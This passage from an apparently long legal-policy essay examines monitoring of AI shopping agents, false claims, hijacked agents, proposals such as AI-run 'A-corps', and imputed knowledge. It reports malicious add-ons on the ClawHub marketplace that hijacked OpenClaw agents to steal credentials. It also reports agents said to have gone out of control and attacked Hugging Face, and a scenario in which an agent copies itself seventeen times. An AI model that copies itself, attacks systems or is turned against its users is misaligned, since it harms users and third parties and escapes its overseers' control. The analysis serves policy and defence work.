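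A monitor from a different developer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those were test questions, so the figure may not apply to shopping. But an agent that favours products at the top of the page could easily have a monitor with the same bias.

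Much of this work doesn't need an AI model. Ordinary software can match a barcode and compare two prices, and the wording of a product description won't affect the result. A well-designed monitor would use a model only where judgement is necessary, such as deciding whether two hotel rooms are comparable.

Customers also have to know whether the monitor works. DoNotPay began in 2015 by helping people contest parking tickets, which suits software for some of the same reasons as flight claims. It later promised much more, including a service that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that this service didn't work. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence, and requires the company to notify people who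 subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

Few customers could have found this out for themselves, because a monitor that reports no problems may have checked everything or nothing. Independent testers could find out by making 200 purchases, 40 of them with known overcharges, and publishing how many overcharges the monitor caught and how many correct charges it flagged. They would have to keep the overcharges secret and repeat the test with new ones, or companies would build monitors that pass the test but miss other overcharges.

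### False alarms and invented claims

A monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of honest purchases can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks a million purchases, of which 1% involved steering. It catches 90% of those, but also flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Purchases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |

Only about 15% of the 58,500 alerts would be correct. This might be tolerable if a person checked each alert before acting on it. If the software filed a claim for every alert, it would bury the good claims among tens of thousands of bad ones, and companies would have a good excuse to ignore them all.

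Some people deliberately file false claims, and software makes that easy too. Western Alliance Bank, which handles payments in US settlements, reported more than 80 million claims with strong signs of fraud in 2023, compared with about 400,000 in 2021. The bank sells services to claims administrators, so it has some interest in drawing attention to fraud. The number of claims is also a poor guide to the money lost, because one person with a program can file a million claims and have every one rejected. Still, a 200-fold increase in two years suggests that administrators can't rely on forms that require only a name and an address.

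False claims can take money from victims when a settlement divides a fixed fund among claimants. If 10,000 genuine claimants share $4 million, each receives $400. If programs add 390,000 false claims that nobody catches, each genuine claimant receives $10. If the settlement instead pays each claimant a fixed $4 and returns the rest to the company, the false claims cost the company $1.56 million.

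Administrators can demand receipts, but this also deters honest people who threw theirs away. Flight claims largely avoid the problem because the airline can check each name against its passenger list. A monitoring agent could attach order numbers, like the ticket numbers in the rail example. That would expose invented purchases, but not real purchases that the monitor had wrongly flagged.

Charging providers for false claims could make their monitors more careful. In the example of a million purchases, a provider that kept 35% of each $4 recovered would earn $12,600 from its 9,000 correct claims. If it were charged 30 cents for each of its 49,500 false claims, it would owe $14,850, more than it earned. If it cut false claims to 0.5% of honest purchases, it would owe only $1,485.

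## Hijacked agents: who can act when the agent itself is harmed

An agent can also harm its principal when an outsider takes control of it. In early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used to book fitness classes. The add-ons appeared on ClawHub, a public marketplace where users get new abilities for their agents. They looked like ordinary tools for summarising YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets, but they stole users' passwords and wallet keys.

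### What happened to the victims

*ClawHavoc* (2026), a post by the security firm Koi, credits Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent with discovering a campaign of malicious add-ons. Koi wrote the post in the agent's voice. In its account, the agent asked what was in the add-ons it kept installing, and the two then checked all 2,857 on the marketplace. They found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, and Yomtov confirmed every finding himself. By 16 February Koi had found 824, including some that posed as security scanners. Koi sells scanning software, so the post also advertises its product, but other researchers found the same campaign.

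Nobody knows how many people the add-ons reached. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) traced 354 of them to a single account with almost 7,000 downloads, but one person could have downloaded several. The attackers also inflated their download counts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), so there may be far fewer than 7,000 victims.

OpenSourceMalware had warned the marketplace's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times. Most of the add-ons were still online when Steinberger replied. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that the maintainer admitted the marketplace was impossible to secure.

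OpenClaw then let signed-in users report suspicious add-ons, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), and began scanning every add-on daily and blocking downloads of those it found malicious. The marketplace has since removed or labelled the add-ons from the early campaigns, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These measures protect future users, but OpenClaw's announcement did not mention contacting people who had already installed a malicious add-on. Those people could find out from the news or by running a checking tool that Koi had released.

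The law probably didn't require anyone to tell users about the theft. Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone steals personal data the companies hold, but these thieves took the data from users' own computers.

No one seems to have sued over the add-ons. People notice when a cryptocurrency wallet is empty, but they may not connect the loss with a weather tool they installed weeks earlier. Those who do still have to find the thief, and the marketplace let anyone with a week-old account publish add-ons without proving who they were. OpenClaw is a free, open-source project, so a lawsuit against it would probably recover little. US law also generally protects websites from liability for what their users upload.

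Lawyers have been quicker to act when the agents belong to a large company. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The state of California filed its own case on 16 November. Both the nonprofit and the state knew which company to sue, although neither was the target of the attack.

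### Damage to a tool

Harm to an agent usually means that someone has damaged or misused a tool, and the person who owns or relies on it can sue. It could also mean that someone has wronged the agent itself, as one might wrong a person, but current law does not recognise such a wrong.

An OpenClaw user could sue a thief for the stolen money if the thief were found, but suing over the tampering alone would be harder. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers. A hijacked agent may keep working normally for its user while it also works for the thief. An evening spent reinstalling a free program also falls far short of the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

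OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, but many agents run on their provider's servers. Suppose an attacker alters one of these agents so that a million users each overpay by $4, and the provider spends $50,000 on repairs. The provider has a claim worth pursuing, but each user's claim would cost more to pursue than it could recover. The provider has no reason to add the users' $4 million to its case. It may even prefer that they never learn of the attack, since they might blame it for poor security.

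### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe how hard it could be to work out which agent did what. In their story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

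They call for two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links everything an agent does to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. They think this matters because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and a person's fear of being sued can't influence decisions they don't know about.

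One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Each official action would carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and any action without one would have no legal effect. The AI manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to a set amount.

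The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. Its managers would therefore have reason to admit only agents that share their goals. They would also have reason to obey the law, because damages would drain those resources. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go broke. Their argument is practical, and they say it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

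If a malicious add-on stole $2,000 from an A-corp, the A-corp could sue. The agents running it would want the money back and might have noticed the theft, so the same party could both notice the harm and pursue it. The proposal would also help people harmed by add-ons if marketplaces accepted uploads only from A-corps with known owners, though some attackers would use stolen identities.

The certificate is a weak point. An attacker who got hold of one could sign contracts and give away property, and the law would treat these as the A-corp's own acts. Careless A-corps might eventually go out of business, as Arbel and colleagues predict, but until then people who dealt with them would lose money.

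Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced agents to become "consumers of law", which use contracts and courts to get things done. In one example, a start-up's market-research agent buys data that the seller never delivers. The agent might demand a refund or sue. Another agent might go to court after a business partner leaks the start-up's secrets.

In both examples the loss belongs to the start-up, which can already sue. The agent would help by noticing the breach and preparing the case, but it could not file the case for the start-up in federal court, where a company must appear through a licensed lawyer. Kolt acknowledges that agents face significant legal obstacles to suing.

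A third proposal keeps agents as property. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) want governments to register each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. They argue that the law struggles to decide who is responsible for harm an agent causes and who owns the value it creates. The register would identify someone victims could sue, but it would not allow the agent itself to sue.

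### Children, companies and a monkey

The law has long let some people and organisations sue through others:

| Who has the claim | Who acts | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| A child | A parent or other guardian | The child |
| A company | Its directors, or sometimes its shareholders | The company |
| The principal of a hijacked agent | The principal | The principal |
| An A-corp, if the law allowed them | Its AI managers, probably through a lawyer | The A-corp, and ultimately its human owners |

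Children and companies also have some protection against their representatives. A judge often has to approve a settlement of a child's claim. If directors wrongly refuse to sue, perhaps because they caused the harm themselves, shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf.

Animals are a closer comparison, because someone can plausibly wrong an animal even though the law treats it as property. In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, took photographs of himself with wildlife photographer David Slater's camera. Slater published them, and the animal rights group PETA sued on Naruto's behalf for copyright infringement.

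The Ninth Circuit ruled against Naruto in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). The judges had to follow an earlier decision, about whales and dolphins, that an animal can have standing under the US Constitution. But the Copyright Act doesn't expressly allow animals to sue, and the judges would not assume that Congress had meant to let them. They also held that PETA could not serve as Naruto's "next friend", a person who sues for someone unable to do so. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and the law lets next friends act only for humans.

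By then PETA had made a deal with Slater, who promised a quarter of his future income from the photographs to charities that protect macaques. Naruto was not a party to the deal, and the judges complained that PETA seemed to be using him as a pawn.

A court would probably treat an AI agent much the same way. Unlike a monkey, the agent could write its own legal complaint, but that would make no difference unless a statute gave it a right to sue. Legislators can grant such rights to almost anything. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to represent it. The US states of Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

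### The case against letting agents sue

When someone hijacks or steers an agent, the money lost nearly always belongs to a person or company that can already sue. Giving the agent a claim as well could make the wrongdoer pay twice for one loss. If the agent's damages went to its principal, the second claim would achieve nothing, and if they went to its provider, the provider might profit from an attack that its own poor security allowed.

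It is also unclear who would speak for the agent. Its provider trains it and can change what it wants, so a provider that steered its users could train the agent never to complain. A hijacker could have a thousand agents bring false claims against a competitor. A judge would have trouble telling whether an agent was pursuing its own interests or those of whoever last altered it.

If an attacker corrupts an agent and its 17 copies, it is also unclear whether there is one victim or 18. Arbel and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the claim to the A-corp, however many agents run it.

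But an A-corp could also help its owners avoid paying for harm. Suppose one with $10,000 in the bank steers a million shoppers into overpaying by $4 each and passes the profits to its owners as they come in. If the victims can collect only from the A-corp, they get a cent each. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold responsible any owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the victims would have to prove what the owners could have done. Legislators could instead require insurance, as they do for cars.

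This argument seems persuasive for financial losses. Linking agents to identifiable people would help victims, and it doesn't require agents to have rights. The argument would change if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, because an agent might then suffer a harm that no principal shared. Even then, it would be safer for an independent guardian answerable to a court to bring the claim than for the provider or whoever controlled the agent to do so.

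### When an agent knows and its principal doesn't

An agent that can't sue may still have the best evidence of a harm. Under American agency law, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. Courts also usually treat the principal as knowing whatever the agent knows about the task, even if the agent kept quiet. This rule, called imputed knowledge, stops people from using an agent to avoid awkward facts and encourages them to choose agents who report what they know.

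Courts make an exception for disloyal agents. If an agent is acting entirely for itself or for someone other than the principal, a court will generally not impute its knowledge to the principal. Otherwise, an employer would be treated as knowing about an employee's embezzlement from the day it began.

A victim can lose a claim because of imputed knowledge, since many time limits start when the victim discovers the harm or reasonably should have discovered it. In California, for example, the limit for fraud is three years from that point.

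Suppose a supplier deliberately charges a bakery $60,000 for an oven but delivers a $40,000 model. The bakery's AI agent compares the delivery note with the invoice, logs the mismatch on 1 March 2027 and pays anyway. Nobody reads the log until an accountant finds the entry on 1 June 2030.

| When the time limit starts | Last day to sue |
|---|---|
| The agent logs the mismatch, 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2030 |
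| A careful owner would have read the log, say 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2030 |
| The accountant finds the entry, 1 June 2030 | 1 June 2033 |

The bakery can recover its $20,000 only if the court chooses the last of these dates. For some claims, the date of discovery doesn't matter. Under the sales law of most US states, a buyer generally has four years from delivery to sue for breach of contract, even if the buyer didn't know about the breach.

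### Whether these rules reach software

The rules on reporting and imputed knowledge probably don't apply directly to AI agents. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control and can't face penalties for misbehaving. As with the duty of loyalty, the law treats the software as its user's instrument.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Singapore's highest court avoided deciding what the software knew. It looked instead at whether the programmer had known of the mistake, and ruled for the seller. That program followed fixed rules, but a modern AI agent can recognise a mistake that its developer never imagined, so the developer's knowledge would be a poor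 guide.

The oven supplier might argue instead that the company providing the AI agent is the bakery's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A court that applied this idea to the bakery might treat it as knowing whatever the provider knew, but it's possible that nobody at the provider saw the log. If the provider were steering its users, the exception for disloyal agents should prevent its knowledge from being attributed to them. The same reasoning should protect someone whose agent was under a hijacker's control.

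Even without imputed knowledge, the supplier has a good argument that the bakery should have read its own log. A court might well accept this argument against a business buying a $60,000 oven, but should be much slower to accept it against a shopper whose agent records hundreds of small purchases.

Treating people as knowing what their AI agents know would be unfair unless someone also had a duty to tell them. A human bookkeeper who noticed the $20,000 discrepancy and said nothing might have to compensate the bakery. If an AI agent said nothing, the bakery would have to sue the provider, whose terms may limit damages to a few months' fees. The bakery would then lose its claim against the supplier and recover almost nothing from the provider.

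Deciding what an AI agent knows is also difficult. Agency law imputes to the principal what a human agent knew or had reason to know. An AI agent may have access to every receipt and price list its principal has received, and could work out almost any overcharge if asked. If all of that counted as the principal's knowledge, the time limit would nearly always start on the day of the purchase.

A better rule for consumers would start the time limit when the agent sends a clear warning that a reasonable person would read. A line in a log or one warning among hundreds of false alarms would not be enough. Businesses might have to check their logs regularly, as they already check their accounts. But companies should not be able to use the rule to deny knowledge of their own wrongdoing. If a shop's agent logged that the shop was overcharging customers, the shop should still be responsible even if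 its managers never read the log.
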